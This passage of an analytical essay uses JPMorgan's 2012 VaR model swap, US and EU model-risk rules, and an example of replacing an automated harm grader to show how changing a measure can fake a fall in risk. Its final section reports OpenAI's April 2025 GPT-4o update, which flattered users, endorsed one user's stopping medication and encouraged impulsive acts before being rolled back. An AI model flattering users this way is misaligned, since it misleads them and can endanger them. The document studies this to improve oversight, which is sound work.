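A proper approval of the implementation would have started with a list of everything that contributed to the daily figure, which should have exposed the component that nobody had reviewed. It would have recorded the version of each file, included test results from those files and named the people allowed to change them. It would also have lapsed whenever someone edited a formula, at least until the tests had passed again. This is too much work for every spreadsheet in a bank. Thorne and Collins suggest matching the scrutiny of a spreadsheet to the importance of the decision it supports, whatever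 its size or complexity. By that standard, the workbooks that determined how much risk the CIO could take deserved as much scrutiny as almost any software the bank ran.

In an AI system, the model snapshot that a team has evaluated corresponds to the approved design, while the running implementation also includes everything that handles requests between that snapshot and its users. A fault in the serving software can make answers worse even if the weights are the same ones the team tested. The team therefore needs to run its tests through the same system that handles users' requests, and repeat them when any part of that system changes.

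## Telling a change in the measure from a change in the risk

A risk figure can fall because the risk has fallen or because someone has changed how the figure is calculated. If both happen in the same quarter, the reported change mixes the two effects. Anyone who runs the new model on the old data can then separate them with simple arithmetic.

Let f0 be the old measuring model and f1 the new one. Let x0 be the system before the change, such as a portfolio on a given day, and x1 the system afterwards. The reported change is f1(x1) − f0(x0). Adding and subtracting f1(x0), the new model's result for the old system, gives:

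f1(x1) − f0(x0) = [f1(x0) − f0(x0)] + [f1(x1) − f1(x0)]

The left bracket compares two models on the same system, so it contains only the effect of the new model. The right bracket applies the new model to the system at two dates, so it contains only the change in the system, as that model measures it.

Suppose someone weighs themselves on two bathroom scales on the same day, and the old one shows 80 kg and the new one 75 kg. If the new scale shows 76 kg a month later, they have gained 1 kg, though comparing that reading with the old scale's 80 kg would suggest they had lost 4 kg.

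Ordinary reporting leaves out f1(x0). A monthly report needs only last month's figure from the old model and this month's figure from the new one, so someone has to decide to run the new model on last month's data as well.

In a May 2013 letter to three US bank regulators, Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee that investigated the whale trades, listed how successive models had changed JPMorgan's VaR in 2012 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). The CIO's figure halved in January, nearly doubled in May when the bank brought the old model back, and fell by about 20% in September under yet another model. Levin found it difficult to understand how the same derivatives could become so much less risky, then more, then less again, each time overnight. Almost all of each move belongs in the left bracket, because a portfolio of that size cannot change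 much in a day.

### The old and new VaR from January to April 2012

The Senate staff's report on the trades gives results from both models for the same days, which makes the calculation possible for JPMorgan. For the positions of 27 January, the old model gave $132 million, as it had the day before, and the new one gave $66 million. By 6 April, the old model gave $192 million and the new one $68 million.

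| CIO's VaR | Old model | New model | New model lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | $132 million | $66 million | 50% |
| 6 April | $192 million | $68 million | 65% |
| Change | +$60 million | +$2 million | |

The new model's April figure was $64 million lower than the old model's January figure. The change of model lowered the figure by $66 million, and the change in the portfolio raised it by $2 million. So the risk had not fallen, even as measured by the new model.

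The increase of only $2 million is suspicious in itself. The traders tripled the net face value of the credit portfolio during the first quarter. VaR would not necessarily triple too, because new positions can offset old ones and the CIO also held other investments, but a 3% rise is very small. The old model's figure rose by 45% over the same ten weeks.

The identity can also be written in the other order, using the old model to measure the change in the portfolio:

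f1(x1) − f0(x0) = [f0(x1) − f0(x0)] + [f1(x1) − f0(x1)]

The total is still −$64 million, but now the change in the portfolio accounts for +$60 million and the change of model for −$124 million. Both splits are arithmetically correct. They differ because the new model lowered the measured risk of the January portfolio by $66 million and that of the April portfolio by $124 million.

The gap between the two models' results widened to 65%, more than the 30 to 50% that the Senate staff's report states for the period as a whole. If the new model had halved every result, the gap would have stayed at 50%. The traders had therefore added mostly positions to which the old model assigned a lot of risk and the new model very little. A model that gave too much credit for offsetting positions would produce this pattern, and the traders were buying contracts meant to offset others. The totals alone can't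 confirm that explanation or show which model was more accurate, but they do show that the trades made after 27 January are the ones to examine.

A test on the day of the replacement could not have revealed this, because the traders had not yet made those trades. The bank needed to keep running the old model alongside the new one for some weeks and watch the ratio as well as the totals.

### A limit that keeps its force

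The bank kept the CIO's limit at $95 million under the new model. In January the new model's risk figure was half the old model's, so a limit of $47.5 million would have been as strict as the old one. The CIO would have exceeded that converted limit on both dates, with $66 million in January and $68 million in April. A limit of $70 million, which someone in the bank had recommended, would not have been exceeded on either date, even though by 6 April the old model put the CIO's risk at twice the $95 million limit.

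Even the converted limit would have gone out of date. By April the new model's result was about 35% of the old model's, so a limit as strict as the original would have been about $34 million. At that ratio, the recommended $70 million limit was equivalent to about $198 million on the old scale, and the $95 million limit that the bank kept to about $268 million.

One way around this is to convert the limit again every week or so, but then the traders' limit keeps changing and each revision invites arguments. It is simpler to keep the old limit on the old model for a while and make the traders stay within both that limit and the new model's. If the old model exaggerates the risk, the bank will forgo some profitable trades during that period, but this cost is small compared with the loss in this case. It ends once the bank has enough evidence about the new model to set a limit for it from scratch.

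### The case that the old model was too high

All of this assumes the old model was a reasonable yardstick, but people in the CIO thought it was a bad one. The best argument for their view came from Patrick Hagan, who built the replacement. According to a footnote in Levin's letter, he told Senate investigators that losses should have exceeded the old model's figure on about 5 days in 100 but had not done so once in the preceding year.

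A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model would have produced around 12 such days, which risk managers call exceedances. Comparing forecasts with later results in this way is called backtesting. If each day has a 5% chance of an exceedance and the days are independent, the probability of none in a year is:

0.95^250 ≈ 0.0000027

That is about 3 in a million, which makes it very hard to maintain that the old model was accurate for that year's positions. But the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that days are independent. Bad days in markets tend to come together, which makes a year without exceedances more likely. In the extreme case where all five days of a trading week either exceed the figure or stay within it, the year has only 50 independent chances and the probability rises to about 8%. The actual probability lies somewhere between the two. Exceedances also become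 rarer if the daily results include steady income, such as interest, that offsets part of the trading losses.

Even with those reservations, the record supports a substantial correction. Suppose daily results are independent and normally distributed. If the correct VaR was 20% below the old model's, about the reduction Hagan expected from his own model, the chance of a year without exceedances was under 1%. If the correct VaR was half the old model's, the chance was about 88%. By itself, one year without exceedances therefore fits a halving of VaR better than a 20% cut.

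But evidence that f0 was too high does not show that f1 was right. The same record would have supported any replacement that gave a much lower number, including one whose spreadsheet divided by the wrong number. To support the new model, the bank needed to run it over the same 250 days and count the exceedances. Around 12 would have been encouraging, and 40 would have been a clear reason to reject it.

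The record also covered the previous year's portfolio, which the traders then changed. On 10 April 2012 the credit portfolio lost about $400 million. Four days earlier, the CIO's VaR had been roughly a sixth of that under the new model and half of it under the old one. One such loss does not refute either model, since VaR allows for occasional larger losses and does not limit their size. If returns followed a bell curve, a loss of twice the VaR would occur about once in eight years, and one of six times the VaR practically never. Real markets produce large losses more often than that, so these odds are too extreme, but they still suggest that the old model, which probably overstated risk in 2011, was if anything understating it by April 2012.

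Levin wrote that the old model had portrayed the risk much more accurately than the new one. That comparison seems right, but the old model could still have been inaccurate. The older models had not been thoroughly reviewed either. When the OCC, the bank's main regulator, examined JPMorgan's VaR models later in 2012, it learned that the bank's reviewers had never finished checking the model used for the CIO's regulatory VaR. The developers had not supplied the documents, and the CIO had used the model for several years anyway. Comparing an old model with a new one shows how much their results differ, but measuring the error in either requires comparing its results with actual outcomes.

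### The $6.3 billion projection

JPMorgan had other measures of the same portfolio that it had not replaced. One was the Comprehensive Risk Measure (CRM), which the bank's quantitative research group calculated for capital purposes. While VaR here covers one ordinary day, the CRM estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed only one time in a hundred over a year of severe market stress.

At the end of February 2012, the comprehensive risk measure for JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office reached $6.3 billion. According to Levin's letter, it had risen by more than 300% in under seven weeks, which puts the earlier figure below about $1.6 billion. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the office, called the result "difficult for us to imagine" and "garbage". The head of the research group replied that the increase came from the $33 billion of credit exposure the traders had added.

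Weiland blamed the model, while the head of research blamed the portfolio. They could have settled this by running the same version of the CRM on the early January positions and then adding the later trades in batches. If the figure jumped when they added a particular batch, the cause was in those trades, and they could then have discussed whether the CRM treated them sensibly.

The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, and Weiland told the Senate hearing that the projection had turned out to be accurate. The match was partly luck, because the CRM estimated a loss that should be exceeded only once in a hundred stressed years, and Levin describes the credit markets of 2012 as relatively benign. If the CRM had been right about stressed markets, a fairly calm year should have cost the bank much less. The measure was more valuable for its direction and timing. It quadrupled while the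 traders were building the positions, whereas the new VaR model hardly reacted. Levin argues that the warning came early enough to have prevented the very large trades of the second half of March.

Other measures also rose. Levin counts five risk limits and advisory levels on the credit portfolio, and the CIO broke all of them. It recorded six breaches in the last quarter of 2011, 170 in the first quarter of 2012 and 160 in April alone. One limit capped the CIO's loss if credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for bearing default risk, widened slightly. The CIO exceeded this limit for 71 trading days in a row, and by the end it was more than 1,000% over. Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, called the limit "old and outdated".

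She may have been right about that limit. But when a replaced measure falls while several unchanged measures of the same portfolio rise steeply, the replacement is the first thing to suspect. This cross-check requires no mathematics and no access to the old model. Its weakness is that people can dismiss each unwelcome measure separately as too crude or too conservative, as people in the CIO did with one measure after another.

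### Re-sorting the positions

Staff also tried to lower the CRM. In early March Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, proposed to Drew that they do to the CRM what they had already done to VaR. Hagan began work on a revised version, though it is unclear how much of it the bank adopted.

Another approach left the formulas unchanged. Under the bank's rules, the CRM covered tranches, and a separate calculation, the Incremental Risk Charge, covered contracts on whole indices. On 21 March Hagan suggested that the bank treat the division between the two as a matter of labelling and choose whichever split gave the lowest capital charge. Levin reports that several colleagues reprimanded him for putting this in an email, but analysts from the research group still worked on the idea with him.

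The final arrangement let the CIO choose the initial split that minimised the charge, but each contract then had to stay where the CIO had put it. This was a sensible precaution because it prevented the CIO from re-sorting its old positions each time the market moved. The CIO could still put new trades wherever they added least to the charge.

Moving a contract from one book to the other does not make it less likely to lose money, even if the rules for assigning contracts to books were as arbitrary as Hagan thought. In the decomposition, f includes both the formulas and the rule that decides which formula applies to each position. If an organisation records changes to its formulas but ignores changes to this rule, it will mistake the resulting fall in measured risk for a fall in the portfolio's actual risk.

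### Who should have to prove what

The Senate staff recommended that regulators investigate risk models that substantially lower measured risk. The recommendation deliberately leaves out models that raise it, which can be just as wrong. But if Kwak is right that banks already look for errors in high figures, outside scrutiny is most useful for low ones.

Levin went further in his letter and wanted regulators to bar unconventional modelling techniques until a bank had shown they were at least as accurate and reliable as the ones they replaced. He had in mind West End, the component of the CIO's VaR model that had never gone through review. Under the existing guidance, an unusual technique was only a reason for examiners to ask more questions.

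Levin's proposal would have caught the January model, but it would also delay good models, because it takes time to show that a model is accurate. Between 27 January and 6 April, a correct VaR model should have produced only two or three exceedances. A model that understated risk enough to produce twice as many on average could easily have produced only three or four by chance. Running a new model on past data speeds up the test, but can't show how the model would handle positions nobody has yet taken. The rule therefore works best if the new model can run in the background, without being used for any limits, while the evidence accumulates.

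Levin's account of how the project started is a further reason to put the burden on the bank. He writes that in the early summer of 2011, Martin-Artajo asked Hagan for new models with the goal of producing lower results. In describing the VaR model, Hagan called it "conservative" and did not mention that goal. A developer who starts from the desired result can usually find respectable reasons for each choice, and a reviewer who checks only the choices may find nothing wrong.

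### Whether banks' own models understate risk

One bank's behaviour can't show how common the problem is, so economists have looked for it in larger samples, mostly by comparing banks that gain a lot from low risk estimates with banks that gain little.

Plosser and Santos (2018), *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, has the design closest to the left bracket. They studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower and each bank estimates that borrower's risk for its regulator. Because the borrower is the same, differences between the estimates come from the banks and their models. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. Their estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that the estimates contained less information. In a 2014 version of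 the paper, Plosser and Santos found that the estimated probability of default could differ by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio.

That design shows that banks disagree in a self-serving direction, but finding out which of them is right requires data on what happened to the loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used data on individual loans in Germany, where regulators had begun to let banks' own models determine their capital requirements. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported it more. In an earlier version for the European Central Bank, Behn and colleagues estimated that default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. For loans with a predicted default rate of 1%, the true rate would be 1.5% to 2%.

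Both of these studies concern loans. For trading portfolios, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often banks' losses exceeded the VaR the banks had reported. When a bank's equity fell, it had substantially more exceedances in the following quarter. Underreporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures. Turbulent markets could also explain the link between equity and exceedances, because they can reduce banks' equity and produce exceedances even if no bank has manipulated its model. Begley and colleagues therefore examined a point in the international capital rules at which the expected benefit of underreporting jumps, and treated the change in banks' behaviour around it as evidence that the incentive was the cause.

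*Banks Next Top Model* (2022) comes closest to JPMorgan's case because it studies the replacement of one market-risk model by another. After US regulators changed their rules to capture market risk better, the affected banks reported 35% less risk, with a larger fall at banks with bigger trading businesses. Underreporting also rose by 50%, which suggests that much of the fall came from the change in the measure rather than from banks selling risky positions. The study also found that banks with a history of underreporting were less likely to report a switch to a model that would have raised their capital requirements.

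Together these studies make it reasonable to expect that a bank's models will underestimate risk on average where a lower figure saves the bank money. They don't establish that any particular model is wrong, and a bank can go on for a year or more using a model that overestimates risk, as the CIO did with its old VaR model. The studies also don't distinguish well between deliberate understatement and a tendency to stop looking for errors once the answer is convenient. That distinction matters less when deciding whether to trust a new model than when assigning blame, because the same checks apply whether or not the understatement is deliberate.

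### A new grader that halves the rate of harmful answers

Suppose a company uses an automated grader to check 10,000 of its customer chatbot's answers each week. The grader flags 200 as harmful, or 2%. The company then replaces the grader. The new one flags 100, and the weekly report shows that the rate of harmful answers has halved.

The company should first run the new grader on the answers the old one scored. If it flags 100 of those too, the change of grader accounts for the entire fall and the chatbot is no safer than before. This test doesn't show whether the new grader is better or worse than the old one.

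The reported rate depends on three quantities. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and a the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then:

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × a

Quite different combinations give the same result. The table shows two situations that could explain the fall from 200 to 100, assuming the old grader also flagged everything the new one flags.

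| | Harmful answers among the 10,000 | Old grader flags | New grader flags | Flagged only by the old grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grader is better | 100 | 95 harmful, 105 harmless | 95 harmful, 5 harmless | 100 harmless |
| New grader is worse | 200 | 190 harmful, 10 harmless | 95 harmful, 5 harmless | 95 harmful, 5 harmless |

The weekly report would be the same whether the new grader catches as much harm as before and has almost stopped raising false alarms, or misses more than half of the harmful answers. When harm is rare, a small change in how often a grader flags harmless answers can move the reported rate as much as a collapse in its ability to detect harm. In this example, cutting the false alarm rate by one percentage point lowers the reported rate as much as cutting the detection rate from 95% to about 48%.

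The last column shows how to tell the two apart. Someone needs to read the 100 answers on which the graders disagree, without knowing which grader flagged them. Nearly all of these answers will be harmless if the new grader is better, and harmful if it is worse. One person could read them in a day.

Reading the disagreements won't reveal harm that both graders miss. To find it, the company has to sample from the 9,800 answers that neither flagged, which takes more work. If reviewers read 300 of those answers and find no harm, the true rate of harm among the 9,800 could still be as high as about 1%. That would be about 98 harmful answers, nearly as many as the new grader flags in total.

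Suppose the company updates the chatbot a month later. Its rule was to block any update if the old grader flagged more than 250 of 10,000 answers. When it changed graders, it sensibly converted this limit to 125.

| Answers flagged of 10,000 | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot before the update | 200 | 100 |
| Chatbot after the update | 260 | 104 |
| Limit | 250 | 125 |

The update passes under the new grader and fails under the old one. As with VaR, the ratio between the two measures has shifted because the system now produces output that they score differently. The updated chatbot may give a kind of harmful advice that the new grader doesn't detect, or it may have started adding blunt but harmless medical warnings that the old grader wrongly marks as harmful. Converting the limit correctly did not help. The company would learn of the disagreement only if it was still running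 the old grader, and it would then have to reread the disputed answers.

Unlike the measured risk of a fixed portfolio, a chatbot's rate of harmful answers also depends on what users ask. If fewer people ask about medicines in August, the rate may fall even though neither the chatbot nor the grader has changed. To remove this effect, the company can put the same stored questions to both versions of the chatbot. It should also record which answers go to which grader, because sending answers to medical questions to a more lenient grader would lower the overall rate, much as JPMorgan's re-sorting lowered its capital charge.

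A deployer that rents its grader under an alias may lose the old version without warning. If it has kept a sample of past answers with their old scores, it can still calculate the left bracket by having the new grader score them again. Running this sample every day would reveal an unannounced replacement quickly. But the deployer can no longer find out how the old grader would have scored an updated chatbot's answers. The best substitute is a set of answers labelled by people, with fresh ones added after every chatbot update. Without fresh answers, the grader could keep passing the test while missing new kinds of mistakes.

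## What bank supervisors ask when a model changes

In April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan replaced its VaR model, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, jointly published advice on how to check a new model, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter, leaves more to each bank's judgement and does not cover generative AI. By contrast, a bank in the European Union that changes a model used to set its capital has to calculate how far the change moves the result, and it needs permission if the result moves too far.

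### The advice JPMorgan already had

The main idea of the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get it changed. They need the right incentives and enough competence and influence. JPMorgan's Model Review Group had the competence, since it noticed the error-prone spreadsheets and the doubtful prices. It seems to have lacked influence, because it approved the model anyway and the CIO never finished the repairs.

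The regulators had advised against that kind of approval. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to fix them before using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints until then. Risk staff could grant temporary exceptions with controls such as deadlines for the remaining work, but JPMorgan's action plans had no dates.

Much of the other advice also fits what later went wrong at the CIO. The Federal Reserve and OCC said banks should let only approved people change a model's code, and should log every change. They warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk". They wanted banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate material changes before using them. When a bank adjusted a model, it should test the old and new versions against actual outcomes, and expect more work if the new one did no better. For VaR, that would have meant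 counting exceedances under both models. A bank that called a model conservative should define and measure the conservatism, which Hagan did not do when he called his own model conservative.

The regulators had observed that a model's users are less likely to question a result that helps them, and had told banks to seek criticism from people outside the business line. In 2013, Kwak made much the same argument about JPMorgan's spreadsheet error.

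The failure of January 2012 happened despite existing guidance, which the OCC had helped to write. That guidance depended on the bank to follow it and on examiners to notice when the bank didn't. OCC staff learned by email that a new model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, but they asked no questions.

### What the 2026 guidance asks

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

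The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ties the amount of checking to a model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, measured for example by the size of the portfolio. Models whose purpose is to manage financial risk generally rank as riskier. The CIO's VaR model would have scored high on both exposure and purpose. A bank may need to do little more for a model it considers immaterial than list it and watch for signs that it has become important.

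Effective challenge survives in the new text. The people who provide it still need expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. The advice on changing a model is much thinner, though:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model, including how often it changes |
| Material changes | Validate before implementation | No separate advice |
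| Old model against new | Test both against actual outcomes | Comparison with other models is one option |
| Changes to code | Approved people only, with a log | No specific advice |
| Serious defects | No use, or very tight constraints, until fixed | Consider whether corrective action is needed |

A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but may use it sooner if, for instance, it has an "urgent business need". It should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The 2011 text also allowed use before validation, but for cases where a bank could not complete the checks, for example because it had too little data.

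In January 2012 the CIO could have described its limit breach as an urgent business need, a term the agencies do not define. A careful bank would have rejected that argument, since selling positions would also have ended the breach and the people in a hurry stood to gain. Even if the bank had accepted it, the suggested controls could have prevented much of the damage. For example, the bank could have limited the new model's use to existing positions.

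Once a model is in use, the bank should compare its results with real outcomes and check that it still performs as expected. The Federal Reserve lists reasons it might not, such as new products, different clients or a change in the market. These are all changes in the conditions around the model. The list doesn't include a supplier replacing the model itself, which is how a rented AI model usually changes.

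The section on vendor models doesn't fill this gap, because neither the 2011 guidance nor the newer version tells banks to obtain notice of a vendor's updates. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but still expect the bank to understand, validate and monitor the product. The 2011 guidance also told banks to have a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supplying the model, which would be useful advice for anyone using an AI model snapshot with an end date. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the newer expectations for vendor models "streamlined". A bank therefore has to negotiate for notice of updates or detect them with its own tests.

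The bank is responsible for the result either way. In September 2026 the banking agencies proposed new guidance for all types of suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do while performing regulated banking activities.

### Spreadsheets, generative AI and criticism from examiners

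The agencies narrowed the new guidance in three ways that affect how a bank handles model changes.

Bank supervisors no longer count simple arithmetic, "such as those found within spreadsheets", as a model. They also exclude software that follows fixed rules if it has no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would still have qualified as a model because it applied statistical theory, even though staff ran it in Excel. But the formula that divided by a sum instead of an average was simple arithmetic, and so was copying data between workbooks. A bank that applies the exclusion to each step separately could validate the theory and leave those steps to whoever maintains the file. The better reading is that arithmetic inside a model is part of the model. The 2011 guidance supported that reading more clearly because its definition explicitly covered a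 model's inputs, processing and reports.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment. The guidance still covers other AI models. If a bank uses a conventional classifier to screen customer messages for signs of fraud and then replaces it with a language model, the guidance no longer covers that screening. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

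Finally, examiners will not formally criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance. They can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who found JPMorgan's unfinished action plans today would have to argue that using the model in that state was unsafe. That argument seems winnable for a model that governed such a large portfolio, but it would be harder to make for an untested new version of a customer service model, at least until customers were harmed.

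### The agencies' reasons and the objections

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, cites supervisory experience, industry comments and recent advances in modelling. The agencies argue that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. This concern is reasonable, because a fixed yearly review can use up experts' time on a stable, unimportant model while a more important one changes every month.

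The supervisors left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, which might be out of date within months, but a weaker one for giving no advice on changes, since models that change often need that advice most. The 2011 instruction to validate material changes before use mentions no particular technology and would apply to a language model as easily as to a VaR model.

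Critics in the trade press focused on this gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out many of the problems of AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves. In the same publication, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must manage these risks whether or not regulators discuss them. Harker (2026) is more relaxed in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* and thinks examiners already have some of the tools they need.

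There is also a political dispute about how easily examiners should be able to criticise a bank. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make criticism harder, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator was concerned that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

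The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI, but there was no sign of it by early December 2026. The OCC did not mention model updates when it described the planned request, so it is unclear whether the agencies will ask about them. In June, examiners were already questioning banks about AI more informally, in writing and in conversation, without yet telling them what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

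The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Despite the title, it covers ordinary AI, which the US government renamed in an executive order that autumn. The framework suggests judging a system by what could go wrong and how much it does without a person, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

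The framework deals with changes more directly than SR 26-2 does. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may reassess each use of AI when a material change occurs, and document again what the system is allowed to do. The scope, frequency and independence of checks may depend on how fast the system changes and whether it relies on "continuously updated models", a description that fits an alias well. The advice could support opposite conclusions, since one bank might test more often because its provider updates the model every month, while another might decide that monthly updates make full validation impractical.

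The framework also does not require banks to do any of this. The OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework's practical effect will depend on what examiners ask. State examiners may matter as much, since state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for AI in September.

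### Europe's numerical tests

US guidance leaves each bank to decide whether a model change is material, but the EU sets numerical thresholds for changes to models that determine a bank's capital.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes into those that need a supervisor's permission and those that need only notice. An amendment in 2015 extended it to models of trading risk, including VaR. The bank runs its model with and without the change on the same positions, and calculates:

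effect of the change = (result with the change − result without it) / result without it

The top line is the new model's effect on an unchanged portfolio. The bank repeats the calculation for up to 15 business days and takes the largest effect. It can stop after the first day if every relevant risk figure has moved by less than 1%.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025) sets new thresholds for a newer type of trading-risk model. These models use expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, in place of VaR. A change needs permission if it passes the 1% test and then reaches any one of these thresholds:

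| Effect of the change | 2015 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| One risk figure falls | 10% | 15% |
| One risk figure rises | 10% | 20% |
| Combined capital figure falls | 5% | 10% |
| Combined capital figure rises | 5% | 15% |

Banks must give four weeks' notice of changes below the 2025 thresholds and provide extra information about those close to the thresholds. Some changes need permission regardless of their numerical effect, because they meet separate criteria for the model's design or use. Banks can correct errors and make minor adjustments within the approved methods without giving notice, as long as they record them.

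The new thresholds are looser, but they are stricter on falls than on rises. This fits the evidence that banks look harder for mistakes in high risk figures than in low ones. The EU's test for credit-risk models counts only falls. The trend there is also towards fewer approvals. In March 2026 the European Banking Authority proposed to rely more on numerical thresholds for those models and to require only notice of many changes that now need approval, according to the regulatory news site RegAlert.

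JPMorgan's new model reduced VaR by far more than either trading-risk test allows without permission. It halved the CIO's VaR and cut the bank-wide figure by about 33%, so the change would have needed permission even if the bank had tested only its total. The 20% reduction Hagan expected would also have needed permission under both tests. A 12% reduction would have needed permission under the 2015 test but only notice under the 2025 test, unless it lowered the combined figure by 10% or more. These comparisons are rough because the tests use capital figures, which banks calculate differently from the daily VaR behind the CIO's limit.

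To get permission to change a model, a bank has to submit its independent validation report, the size of the change's effect, and the model's current and previous version numbers. In 2012, the reviewers' doubts about JPMorgan's spreadsheets and the forecast that VaR would fall by 44% were in separate emails. Under this requirement, JPMorgan would have had to show its supervisor both together.

A threshold gives banks a reason to keep each change just below it. Five successive changes that each lowered a figure by 9% would cut it by 38% in total, though none would reach 10%. The 2014 regulation forbids banks from splitting a material change into smaller ones and requires them to choose the stricter category when in doubt. Under the 2025 rules, supervisors should treat a group of related changes as one.

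The tests are less likely to catch a model that goes wrong later. The gap between JPMorgan's two models kept widening for ten weeks, and most of that could not have appeared in fifteen days of figures. A new model might agree with the old one on today's portfolio, pass the 1% test, and then badly understate the risk of trades made later.

A bigger limitation for this case is that the European tests apply only to models that set capital. In the United States, too, supervisors had to approve capital models but not models that a bank used only to manage its own risk. The $95 million limit was part of JPMorgan's internal risk management, so a rule like the European one would not necessarily have covered the model behind it. The two uses overlapped somewhat, since the bank had counted on the new VaR model for $0.5 billion of its planned cut in risk-weighted assets. But the traders needed room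 under the internal limit, and the bank did not need a supervisor's approval for the model change that gave them that room.

Any organisation can adopt a similar test for its own limits without waiting for a regulator. A company replacing an automated grader could run both versions on the same stored answers and require approval from someone outside the product team if the new one flags at least 10% fewer. If the old grader flags 200 answers, the new one would need approval if it flags 180 or fewer. A difference of 20 answers is small enough for one person to read in an hour or two. The test is less suited to models that do the work rather than check it, because a new version of a chatbot can make as many mistakes as the old one but more harmful ones.

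## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version had done well in the company's tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw it because it flattered people and encouraged their bad decisions. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

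OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short explanation written just after the withdrawal. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and covers the training and the release decision in much more detail. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

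### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Screenshots are weak evidence, but OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

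By Sunday, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday they began moving users back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. If a company compares each version only with the one before, it may never notice a fault that grows a little with every update. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would make the drift easier to see.

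Altman announced the update on social media, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April mention "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model "more proactive", so the update was not silent in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. But nobody could have learned from these announcements that the model would agree with them more. OpenAI had not measured that change, so it could not have disclosed it. The company had admitted a similar difficulty in August 2024, when it told users that it would like to explain exactly how a new version's answers differed but was still working out how to measure this.

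### How users' ratings entered the training

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

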